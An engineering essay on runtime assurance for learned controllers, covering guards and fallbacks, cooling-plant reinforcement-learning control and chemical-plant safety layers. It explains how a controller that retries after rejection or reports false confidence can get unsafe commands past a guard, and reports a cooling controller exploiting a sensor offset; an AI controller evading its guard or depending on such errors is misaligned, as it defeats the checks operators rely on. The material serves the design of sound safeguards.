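Filters and shields determine which commands are acceptable without looking at what the primary controller proposes. It is often easier to test each proposal on its own, for example by simulating it or having a second neural network rate it. In the draft preprint *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues show that such tests can fail badly if the controller is allowed to try again after a rejection.

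Suppose a guard's test wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands. A planner that uses random sampling or a language model may respond to each rejection with another proposal until one passes. If all its proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the guard admits one within *k* tries with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50.

This can happen without anyone attacking the guard. How much the risk grows depends on how the errors are related. If the test fails under the same circumstances for every proposal, the risk stays at 5% regardless of the number of tries. In the worst case, the test fails under different circumstances for each proposal, and the risk reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20.

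A new controller can therefore weaken an unchanged guard. Replacing a controller that proposes one command per cycle with one that proposes up to 50 could raise the risk in this example from 5% to 92%, even though each test is as accurate as before.

### Certifying a set of commands at once

The repair is to certify a whole set of commands and control the probability that any of them is bad. Wan and colleagues call a command viable if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the fallback able to recover. In each cycle, the guard computes a set of commands estimated to be viable. If the command the controller proposes is in the set, the guard executes it. Otherwise, it engages the fallback.

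The controller can now retry any number of times. It can get a non-viable command executed only if the set contains one, and if the set does contain one, a controller with access to the true state could choose it. The risk from the worst possible controller in a given cycle is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains a non-viable command. No guard can guarantee a lower risk for every controller.

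The guarantee survives replacement only if the controller cannot bypass the guard. The controller must have no other route to the actuator, and nothing it reports may enlarge the set of commands the guard allows. It may suggest commands for the guard to consider, because this can shrink the set but not enlarge it. But if the guard skips its check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a bad controller can avoid the check by always reporting high confidence.

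Let α<sub>*t*</sub> be an upper bound on the probability that the set at step *t* contains a non-viable command, and let η be the residual design risk, the probability that the proof about the plant and the fallback does not hold. Then over *T* steps

P(the system breaks a limit) ≤ α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>*T*</sub> + η.

If every set contains only viable commands and the design proof holds, then at each step the guard either executes a viable command or engages the fallback in a state the fallback can handle, so the system stays within its limits. The system can therefore break a limit only if at least one set is wrong or the design proof fails. The probability of breaking a limit is at most the sum of the probabilities of these events, counting each set's being wrong as a separate event.

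The primary controller does not appear in the bound, so engineers can retrain or replace it, even during a run. Wan and colleagues conclude that the controller is not part of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, as long as nobody changes the state estimate, the computation of the set or the fallback. A worse controller reduces performance because the guard engages the fallback more often.

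However, the sum can grow quickly. A guard that runs 20 times per second takes 72,000 steps in an hour, so at a risk of one in a million per step, the bound for that hour is 7.2% plus η.

Wan and colleagues avoid this by moving all the statistical risk into the state estimate. The estimate becomes a region that, with high probability, contains the true state throughout the run. The guard admits only commands that are viable at every state in the region, and it calculates the set of these commands without random sampling. If the region has probability Γ of failing to contain the true state at some point in the run, the bound is Γ + η, however many steps the run has.

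The tank's trip setting allowed for the gauge error in the same way. With more measurements, it is easy to make the region too small. If an engineer estimates 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

### When two states look alike

No method of computing the set helps if the sensors cannot distinguish a state in which a command is safe from one in which it is dangerous. Consider a car on a road that is either wet or icy. Keeping its present speed is viable on the wet road but not on the icy one. Wan and colleagues' second theorem says that

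risk + β + δ ≥ 1.

The risk is the probability that the guard's set contains a non-viable command on ice. The guard's usefulness is the probability, 1 − β, that it admits the present speed on the wet road. The distance δ is the largest difference, over all events in the sensor data, between an event's probability on the wet road and its probability on the icy road. It is 0 if the data have the same distribution on both roads and 1 if the guard can always tell the roads apart.

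Suppose that δ is 0.1 and that the guard must admit the present speed on the wet road 95% of the time. On ice, the data lead to the same decision with a probability at most 10 percentage points lower, so the guard admits the present speed, which is dangerous there, at least 85% of the time. If the engineers instead require the guard to admit this speed on ice at most 1% of the time, the guard can admit it on the wet road at most 11% of the time.

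The 85% applies only when the road is icy, so if ice is rare, the risk over a year of driving may still be small. The engineers could also avoid the dilemma by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather, admitting only speeds that are safe on ice, or handing over to the fallback. A better sensor would increase δ. More readings from the old sensor help only if they tend to differ at least slightly between the two roads.

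All of this assumes that sensor errors have known probabilities or known bounds. Someone who falsifies measurements can violate either assumption. In the October 2026 preprint that contains the voting condition for corrupted gauges, Al-Eryani also proves that with enough false measurements, a safe and an unsafe course of events can give the monitor identical readings. Faster computers or better detection software therefore cannot remove the tradeoff between missed dangers and needless trips.

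The monitor only needs to determine whether the system is near a limit, not its whole state. In a model of a mobile network with six cells, a guard that had to work out the load of every cell tolerated one corrupted measurement channel, while a guard for a limit on the total load tolerated three. Sensors that an attacker cannot influence help even more. If they are enough to determine the state on their own, the monitor can tolerate false readings from all the others. A monitor that assesses a controller only from the messages it sends has no trustworthy source, so it tolerates no corruption.

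### Tests on small vehicles

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, put the same guard and fallback around four learned controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car, both in simulation and on real hardware. Two imitated recorded driving, one using camera images and the other using lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress around the track. One was a neural network and the other a simple linear formula.

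The control loop ran 20 times per second. In each cycle, the guard computed a region containing every position that the car could reach in the next moments if it held the proposed command. If the region touched a wall or an obstacle, the fallback took over. To prevent rapid switching, the primary controller regained control only after it had proposed safe commands for 25 cycles in a row (1.25 s).

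Musau and colleagues report that, with the guard, the car also got safely past obstacles, although the controllers had trained on a track without any. This is probably the most direct test of replacement, since nobody had to redesign the guard for any of the four controllers. But the obstacles did not move, the guard knew the track in advance, and its model of the car is accurate only at low speeds, typically below 5 metres per second.

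Moving from simulation to the real car did require a change to the guard. The team had to remeasure the constants in the car's model, and one motor constant went from 0.0342 to 0.0037.

In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues used a formally verified fallback adapted from earlier work on aircraft. It accounts for uncertainty in how the vehicle, pedestrians and other cars will move. Their primary controller combines comfort, progress and distance to obstacles into a single cost, so it may accept a smaller distance in return for faster progress. The fallback intervenes only when the choice of actions that can still avoid a collision has become restricted. It significantly reduced the number of collisions in demanding simulations, and the team also drove a real one-fifth-scale vehicle. The reduction falls short of the formal guarantee,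 since a verified fallback should prevent all collisions as long as its assumptions hold.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The safety proof in *SOTER* was correct, but it assumed that both controllers would run once per period, and the drone software ran on an operating system that did not guarantee this. In 104 hours of simulated flight, over about 1,500 km, the fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, in each case because the computer did not run the fallback in time after the guard had decided to switch. The fallback came too late in 31% of cases if the 109 takeovers include the crashes, and in 24% if they don't. The developers expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

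The fallback itself may be unproven. Maderbacher and colleagues observe that verifying it is often the hardest part of the work, and that engineers commonly just assume it is correct and that they know its recoverable set. They point out that without that proof, the architecture loses all its guarantees.

Error bounds for the sensors may also depend on the old controller. Engineers often measure how wrong a state estimate can be using data collected while the system runs. A new controller may drive faster or closer to other vehicles, where the errors could be larger. Wan and colleagues therefore require a bound that holds for every controller. They note that some popular statistical methods do not provide one because they are calibrated on the trajectories of a single controller.

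The theorem also covers only a single guard on a single path to the actuators. A chemical plant may have dozens of valves with separate guards, and each guard's information may depend on what the others do, which would require a new risk calculation.

A guard can enforce only the limits that somebody wrote down. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex guard against collisions and other driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no guard. When they added checkpoints, restricted areas and the fuel budget to the limits, success rose to 73%, and the share of runs that entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. Avoiding a restricted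 area may matter as much as avoiding a collision, for instance if people are working there.

The boundary between the controller and the guard can also be unclear. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still recommend a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models, but in their design such models also help build the description of the surroundings that the monitor relies on. They want the interfaces between learned and conventional parts to have versioned specifications that engineers revise along with the model and its training data. If the guard uses the same vision model as the controller, replacing that model also changes the guard, so the argument for leaving the controller out of the safety case no longer applies.

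### Why the controller must also earn confidence

Hobbs and colleagues favour guards that ignore how the controller works, but they still want some confidence in the controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) give a reason in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, arguing that a monitor's coverage depends on the controller. Coverage is the share of the dangerous situations caused by the controller that the monitor detects and defuses.

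For example, suppose one controller causes 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor resolves 95 of them, leaving five crashes. After more training, the controller causes only 40, but these are mostly of kinds the monitor handles badly, and it resolves 32. That leaves eight crashes, so the vehicle has become less safe even though the controller has improved.

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether further training of a controller could make its safety monitor less effective. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved versions of it at several stages. Each version drove the same routes without a monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed every trip with a separate lidar-based monitor, which could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They found that further training could make the monitor less effective, and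 that the controller could even become safer while the vehicle became less safe.

The networks were still early in training, so the experiment cannot show how common the effect is among well-trained controllers. The experiment also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, for instance by braking hard in front of another car.

The result does not contradict Wan and colleagues' theorem. Their bound allows for the worst possible controller, so no replacement can exceed it. But a coverage of 95% is an average over the situations that a particular controller produced, and it is weak evidence about the next one. For most monitors on open roads, where other people's behaviour is hard to bound, such an average is probably the only kind of evidence available. Their owners would have to test each new controller together with the monitor.

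Even the worst-case bound depends on the controller if an engineer calculates η from the current controller's demand rate. The design risk has to cover a controller that calls on the fallback all the time. Suppose the tank's inlet valve fails to shut once in 1,000 demands. The chance of a failure in a given year is 0.1% if the primary controller needs the valve once that year, but almost 10% if there are 100 trips. An η calculated from the old demand rate could therefore be far too low after the controller is replaced, or after a change to the reward function makes the policy run closer to a limit. The specification should state the highest demand rate that η allows for, and somebody has to count the trips.

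## Learned control of cooling plants: limits, checks and handover to ordinary control

Cooling plants are among the few industrial sites where learned controllers have run full-size equipment for months. Unlike the guards in the previous section, a cooling plant's guard can include a neural network that engineers retrain together with the controller.

A large cooling plant chills water, pumps it through the building to absorb heat, and releases the heat outdoors. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, do most of the cooling, and cooling towers release heat by evaporation. Normally a rule-based program, the sequence of operations, decides which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, a target such as 45°F for the water leaving a chiller. Simple local controllers hold these targets. A learned controller takes over only the choice of setpoints and machines, so the sequence of operations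 remains available as a fallback.

### From advice to direct control

Google (2016) reported that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. That system only made recommendations, and staff decided whether to follow them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the system could do it alone. By August 2018 the software was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

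Gamble and Gao report that the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling when direct control began, and around 30% less after nine months. Both figures compare each plant with its own past performance, so other changes to the equipment or the load may have contributed. The 40% figure is no more reliable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised it for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), which warns that reported savings are not always comparable.

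Gamble and Gao kept the direct controller to a narrower operating range than it could have had, giving up some savings for safety. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but don't say what evidence would justify widening it.

### One control cycle

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public description of such a controller. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, adapted the approach to two commercial buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a primary source that establishes it, but Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

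In the buildings, a cycle went as follows:

1. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It had one minute to decide.
2. It generated up to 100,000 candidate commands, each with 12 values, such as chiller setpoints and the number of pumps. It left out every combination that broke one of 59 limits on commands.
3. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest values of the measurements that had limits, 24 in all. The software removed any candidate predicted to break one of these limits, with a margin for uncertainty.
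4. From the rest, it usually chose the command with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cycles, about 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising command whose effect was less certain, in order to learn from the result.
5. The building management system checked the command against its own safety rules, altered it if necessary and passed it to the equipment.
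6. If no candidate was left, or if the plant had broken a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the sequence of operations took over.

The margin in step 3 was one standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.2°F on average. The command passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F, because the total is 44.7°F, but fails if it is 1°F, because the total is 45.2°F.

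Software can compare a setpoint with a number before sending it, so the limits on commands always hold, but the limits on measurements hold only if the predictions are right. Those predictions came from the same model that estimated energy use, which the team retrained every day. In the previous section's terms, the filter in step 3 is therefore part of the primary controller, and only the limits on commands and the local checks can count as a guard that stays in place when that controller is replaced.

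Searching through so many candidates also makes prediction errors more dangerous. If warmer water takes less energy to produce, the candidate that uses the least energy will often lie close to a temperature limit, where a small prediction error is enough for the plant to exceed the limit. The margin helps if the ten networks disagree, but they all learned from the same data and can all make the same mistake. The margin will then be small even though their predictions are wrong.

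Early versions of the model had a fault of this kind. The rule-based controller had hardly varied its commands, so networks trained on its records often made predictions from the state of the plant alone, without using the commands. Their average error was still low, but a network that predicts the same temperature for every command cannot be used to tell safe commands from unsafe ones.

The team found the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the model's predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships, and the model's average error on them became the main criterion for deploying a new version. The team also eventually trained the model only on data from the learned controller's operation, although they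 had about ten times as much from the old controller.

The 15-minute horizon was too short for some decisions. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so before turning one off, the controller must check that the others will suffice for that long. Otherwise the plant could leave the recoverable set while every temperature was still acceptable. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers and the learned model to choose the other settings.

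### The eight published safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms for the data centres. Most of them correspond to an item in the specification for the tank.

| Published mechanism | Item of the specification |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | Trigger condition |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a broken limit | Fallback |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | Fallback (how it starts) |
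| Checks of each command in the cloud and again on site | Limits |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Trigger condition, if lost contact forces a takeover |
| Rejection of commands with low confidence | Margins on the limits |
| On-site rules and heuristics as a backup | Fallback |
| Human override at any time | Trigger condition |

The data-centre operators defined the limits used in the cloud, and the local control system had its own set. If someone loosened a cloud limit by mistake, the local limit would still apply. This arrangement gives the operators much of the owner's role, though Gamble and Gao do not name a position that must approve changes.

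They also don't describe what happens when communication fails. Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024) does, for a similar commercial system. Gao co-founded Phaidra after working at DeepMind, according to TBPN Digest's *Phaidra raises $50M+ Series B to build AI agents* (2025). In Phaidra's system, a heartbeat monitors the connection, and the plant returns to local control if the connection is lost, sensors drift, limits are wrongly configured or a cyberattack occurs.

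No mechanism on Google's list specifies the assumptions about the plant and its sensors, or the conditions for returning control to the AI. The building trials did have a rule for returning control. The sequence of operations ran by default, and the AI took over only when an operator flipped a switch. If anyone turned the AI off by hand, the fallback stayed latched until Trane flipped the switch again.

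The automatic failover happens only after the plant has broken a limit, which would be too late for the tank. Failover can work for cooling if the limit is well within what the equipment can stand, and Phaidra describes limits on its AI that are inside the range promised to the customer. A cooling mistake also mostly harms equipment and service. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) names overheated devices and the loss of critical services as the main dangers of a bad cooling policy. A chemical plant, where a failure can kill people nearby, would also have a safety system independent of both controllers.

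### Trials in two buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days so that both would get similar weather and a similar mix of days of the week.

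The researchers discarded the first two hours after every changeover because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

This is much better evidence than a comparison with past years. The baseline was also fairly strong, because preparing the buildings for AI had included tuning the rule-based controller. But the trials took place between the cooler and the warmer season. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near capacity and the controller has fewer choices. Savings over a full year could therefore differ, especially in a hot climate.

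The model also changed daily during the trials, and engineers fixed software along the way. In effect, the trials evaluated a procedure for producing controllers, including the engineers' corrections, rather than one fixed controller. Savings grew over time, which may reflect more data, better software or cooler autumn weather. The team could not test its changes separately because each comparison would have needed weeks of operation.

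Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller kept to the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the rule-based one. They show the rates for individual limits only in a chart. They do not give the number of automatic takeovers, and neither do the published accounts of the X-62A.

### Getting the limits from engineers

Before the trials, the team worked with Trane and the facility managers on a list of limits. The managers could easily tell when something was wrong in a given situation. It was much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance, as inequalities that software could check, and they had never needed to do this before. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by the manager and liable to change. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the limits.

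The first lists of limits were too strict in several ways. Some limits contradicted each other, so in some cycles no command satisfied them all. The engineers traced the conflict and corrected it with Trane. Other limits were so tight that both the learned controller and the rule-based one broke them. The team also compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found the rule-based controller taking actions that the learned one would have taken if its limits had allowed it. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits.

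If the old controller took an action without trouble, that is reasonable evidence that the action is safe. But the old controller may have taken it only occasionally or in mild weather, while an optimizer may use it whenever it saves energy, perhaps for days at a time. Before relaxing a limit on the action, someone should check how long the old controller sustained it and what else was happening in the plant at the time.

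Luo and colleagues do not name any limit that was missing at first, perhaps because missing limits are harder to notice. When a limit is too tight, the software has no allowed commands left or wastes energy, and somebody investigates, but a missing limit can go undetected until the controller finds an advantage in doing something the limit should have ruled out. Phaidra warns that operators may know of undocumented constraints and asks them to disclose these before the AI starts. Regularly comparing the new controller with the old one could reveal some of these constraints too, if engineers also looked for actions that only the new controller takes.

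### When the plant changed after training

The cooling plants changed while the controller was running them. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, and recover it at once when someone cleans them. Sensor readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. Engineers also changed the software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment several times during the live trials. Daily retraining was meant to keep the model current, but only around 300 new examples came in per day.

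In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor in the supply pipe, and the 45°F limit applied at the main sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this among the improvements it discovered, since it saved energy without breaking the limit.

It also made the controller dependent on the error. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the main one, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. The model would keep predicting 45°F until it had enough new data, and after a month of operation, one more day adds only about 3% to the training set. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was already at 47°F, and no check based on that sensor would have detected it.

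Phaidra's system treats sensor drift as a reason to return to local control. Doing so gives up some savings but prompts someone to find out which sensor is wrong. If a controller instead compensates for the error, recalibrating the sensor should go through change control, as replacing the tank's valve should. The technician should at least hand the plant to the sequence of operations before recalibrating, and retest the model before giving control back to it.

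### Filtering commands or penalising violations

Engineers can also teach a controller to respect limits by putting them in the reward function. In the buildings, the reward was simply the negative of the plant's energy use, and the limits stayed outside it. With a penalty, the controller would instead try to minimise

energy use + *w* × amount by which the plant exceeds the limit,

where *w* is the price of a violation. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

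Suppose *w* is 30 kWh for each hour spent 1°F above the limit. The controller stays within the limit on a day when the warmer water saves 20 kWh per hour, but scores better by exceeding it on a day when the saving is 40 kWh per hour. A much larger *w* would prevent this, but it might also make the controller overcool the building whenever its predictions were uncertain. A filter rejects the command that would break the limit on both days if the prediction is right.

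Filters are also easier to change safely. The networks in the buildings predicted temperatures, and the software compared these with limits stored in a separate configuration file. An engineer could therefore lower a limit from 45°F to 44°F without changing the model, whereas a controller trained with a penalty would need retraining and new tests. With a penalty, an edit that seems unrelated to safety can also move the effective limit. If someone doubles the weight on energy use, a violation increases the reward once it saves 15 kWh per hour instead of 30.

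More recent work on data centres mostly reaches the same conclusion. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward does not guarantee that a controller stays within its limits. It proposes replacing each unsafe command with the nearest safe one, and testing policies in a simulated copy of the plant before deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a study in which first training the controller on existing behaviour and then correcting the commands it chose reduced temperature violations far more than changing the reward did. The initial training may account for part of the difference.

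A penalty does have the practical advantage that it always leaves a least bad command, whereas a filter can reject every command. This matters little if a proven rule-based controller is ready to take over, but it could matter a lot in a plant without one. A planner in *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for scheduling computing jobs, combines hard limits that it must not exceed with penalties for limits that it may exceed somewhat. This division is probably best for most cooling plants, with the filter enforcing limits that protect equipment and a penalty expressing preferences such as slightly cooler rooms. The fusion case covers the separate problem of comparing two versions of a reward.

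### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether Google still uses the 2018 system in its original form. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's cooling AI in the present tense but gives the 2016 figures. Newer evidence comes from other operators. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who reported savings of 14–21% from a controller that learned from recorded data and ran in a production data centre.

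*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes deploying a controller trained in simulation in stages. The controller would first run a small physical test rig. It would then work in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, where operators would log its commands and compare them with the existing system's, but not carry them out. After that, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Operators can use shadow mode to find commands that would break a known limit, but not to see how the plant would respond to them.

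Most data center operators remain cautious about AI control. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, as Dubie reports for Network World, 31% trusted AI to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes. In an earlier Uptime survey of over 600 operators, covered by IEEE Spectrum, the corresponding figures were one in three and 14%. The building trials divided authority similarly, with the AI choosing settings and people deciding on the limits.

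Phaidra expects its customers to loosen the limits as they become more comfortable with the system. Comfort is a weak reason to do so, because months without trouble inside narrow limits provide little evidence of what happens beyond them. A better basis would be a record of how close the plant came to each limit and how well the fallback performed when it took over.

The question matters more in data centres that train AI models, where the load can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Ordinary controllers respond only once the coolant has warmed, three to five minutes late, so operators overcool the plant as a precaution. Phaidra (2026) announced in March that its learned agent, which reacts to the computers' power use, had reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% in live tests, including at the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave is now extending the agent across its liquid-cooled data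 centres. The figures are Phaidra's own, but the tests compared the agent with well-tuned ordinary controllers on production machines.

Phaidra says operators can now safely raise the water temperature, but warmer water could leave too little margin if the ordinary controller has to take over. Suppose a sudden load heats the coolant 5°F above target under the ordinary controller and 1°F above under the agent. With the agent running, an operator can raise the target by 4°F and the coolant will still peak at the same temperature as before. If the connection fails during a surge and the ordinary controller takes over, the peak could be 4°F higher than before. The processors would probably slow down to protect themselves, so the result might only be lost computing time. To avoid that loss too, the operator would have to keep the water cool enough for the ordinary controller to handle a surge.

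## Chemical and gas plants: independent trips and management of change

If a cooling plant's fallback performs badly, the plant's users usually lose computing time. A chemical plant can explode or release poison, so its owners normally install a shutdown system that is separate from the controller running the process. They also follow a formal procedure for approving equipment changes, which US law requires. A separate shutdown system works much the same whatever controller runs the process, but it is less obvious how the approval procedure should apply to a controller that engineers retrain.

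### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Butadiene is a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates it from substances with similar boiling points. Ordinary controllers ran most of the plant, but they could not handle the effects of rain, snow and sudden temperature changes on this column. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They tried to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

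In 2020 the plant's owner, then part of the chemical company JSR, began a project with Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, to have a reinforcement-learning controller set both valves. Yokogawa had already tried the algorithm, called FKDPP, on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. At Yokkaichi the companies proceeded in four stages:

1. They built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it.
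2. Engineers compared the policy's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves itself.

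The third stage provides better evidence than the shadow mode proposed for data centres, because the accepted commands reach the plant and engineers can see how it responds. But it tests only the commands that operators accepted, so the policy's less familiar commands had no real test until the fourth stage.

The policy ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after nearly a year of testing, and by 2026 it had been in use for over four years. The companies report that it cut steam use by 40% compared with the steam operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may have fallen by less.

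These results come from the two companies. Control Global's article is based on a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at a Yokogawa conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Four years of routine use is still good evidence that the plant's staff find the controller worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence of how much the controller saves, since the companies do not describe a controlled comparison like the alternate-day comparisons in the building trials.

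The cooling controllers chose setpoints, and simple local controllers carried them out. At Yokkaichi the policy sets the valve openings directly, a job ordinary automation had never managed, so if someone stops the policy, an operator has to adjust the valves by hand.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days operators phoned him several times to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could stop it themselves, but an operator who feels obliged to ask first may lose minutes needed for the fallback. The specification should state that any operator may stop the policy without permission.

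### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm for acid gas removal. A liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the liquid to drive off these gases, and the plant reuses the liquid. With too little steam, some of the gas stays in the liquid, which then absorbs less on its next pass, so more hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic, could remain in the product. A controller that saves steam therefore moves the plant towards one of its important limits.

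Yokogawa (2025) reports that it first built a simulator of the plant, trained several coordinated agents on it and evaluated their reliability. It then introduced the agents in three phases, covering more sections of the unit each time, until they controlled the core of the process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulated tests covered a wide range of disturbances and that the plant's interlocks remained "fully intact". An interlock automatically blocks an action or forces a shutdown under a specified condition, for example by closing a feed valve when the pressure is too high.

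The companies report savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. Yokogawa calls these initial results from an implementation still under detailed evaluation. The trade coverage does not independently verify them. Engineer Live gives the same figures and calls them preliminary, and Process Worldwide's *Yokogawa Deploys Multiple Autonomous Control AI Agents at Saudi Gas Plant* lists the company's press release as its source.

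Yokogawa's announcement gives no baseline or measurement period for the reductions in amine and steam use. Both matter because a plant needs less amine and steam when the incoming gas contains less hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. The announcement reports a large drop in manual interventions but doesn't give the number of trips or describe what takes over if an agent fails.

### The layers around the controller

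If the policy at Yokkaichi responded wrongly to the weather and the level in the column began to rise, several layers of protection would be in place to prevent an accident.

The first is a set of limits on the policy's commands. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) hosts a summary of the project's design from before the 35-day run. It describes an output range within the equipment's safe operating specification and a separate rule-based mechanism that can overwrite the policy's output. These are guards like those in the earlier cases, but they may run on the same control system as the policy.

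If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator takes over. A good learned controller can weaken this layer by masking faults. For example, if a valve starts to leak, the controller might keep the level normal by closing the other valve further. The alarm would sound only once the controller could no longer compensate, leaving the operator with less time and a harder problem. An alarm on unusual valve positions would give earlier warning.

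The next layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, its own computer (the logic solver) and usually its own shut-off valves. It shuts down part of the plant when a measurement crosses a trip setting, and does no optimising. The layer after that consists of mechanical devices such as relief valves, which open under pressure without any software.

Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said in his 2026 talk that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout. Yokogawa's control system can also work with emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, though the company does not report how often any of these was triggered.

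In another project in the FDMA summaries, by the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the controller must also warn when the plant is in a state outside the controller's training. The developers must limit how often it wrongly reports that a state is familiar. Such a warning is a useful reason to hand over to the fallback. But the absence of a warning should not relax any other check, because a controller that misreads the plant may also fail to detect that the state is outside its training.

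### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that its failure does not compromise the safety system. An owner who combines the two has to build the control system to the safety standard too, which would be very hard to do with a neural network.

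The trip needs its own level gauge. If it shares one with the controller and that gauge sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps filling the column and the trip never activates. With a separate gauge, a safety system that fails once in 130 demands would stop the other 129 such events.

Even on separate hardware, a trip can be affected by the same error as the policy if engineers use one simulator both to train the policy and to calculate the trip settings. If the simulated liquid level rises too slowly, for example, the policy could run too near the limit and the trip could come too late. Someone should therefore check the trip settings against measurements from the real plant.

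The standard also says that an owner may assume the control system, as a protective layer, reduces risk by a factor of at most 10, unless the control system itself meets the safety standard. However long a learned controller operated successfully, that record would not on its own justify removing a trip that the plant needs to reduce a risk by a factor of 100.

For safety functions that act only occasionally, the standard measures reliability by the average probability of failure on demand. It has four integrity levels. A level 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and a level 2 function between once in 100 and once in 1,000. Levels 3 and 4 are each ten times stricter than the level below.

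Much of this probability comes from faults that nobody notices until the next test. If a device develops such faults at a constant rate λ, and engineers test it at intervals of *T*, a fault that occurs between two tests remains for *T*/2 on average. For small values, the average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

λ*T*/2.

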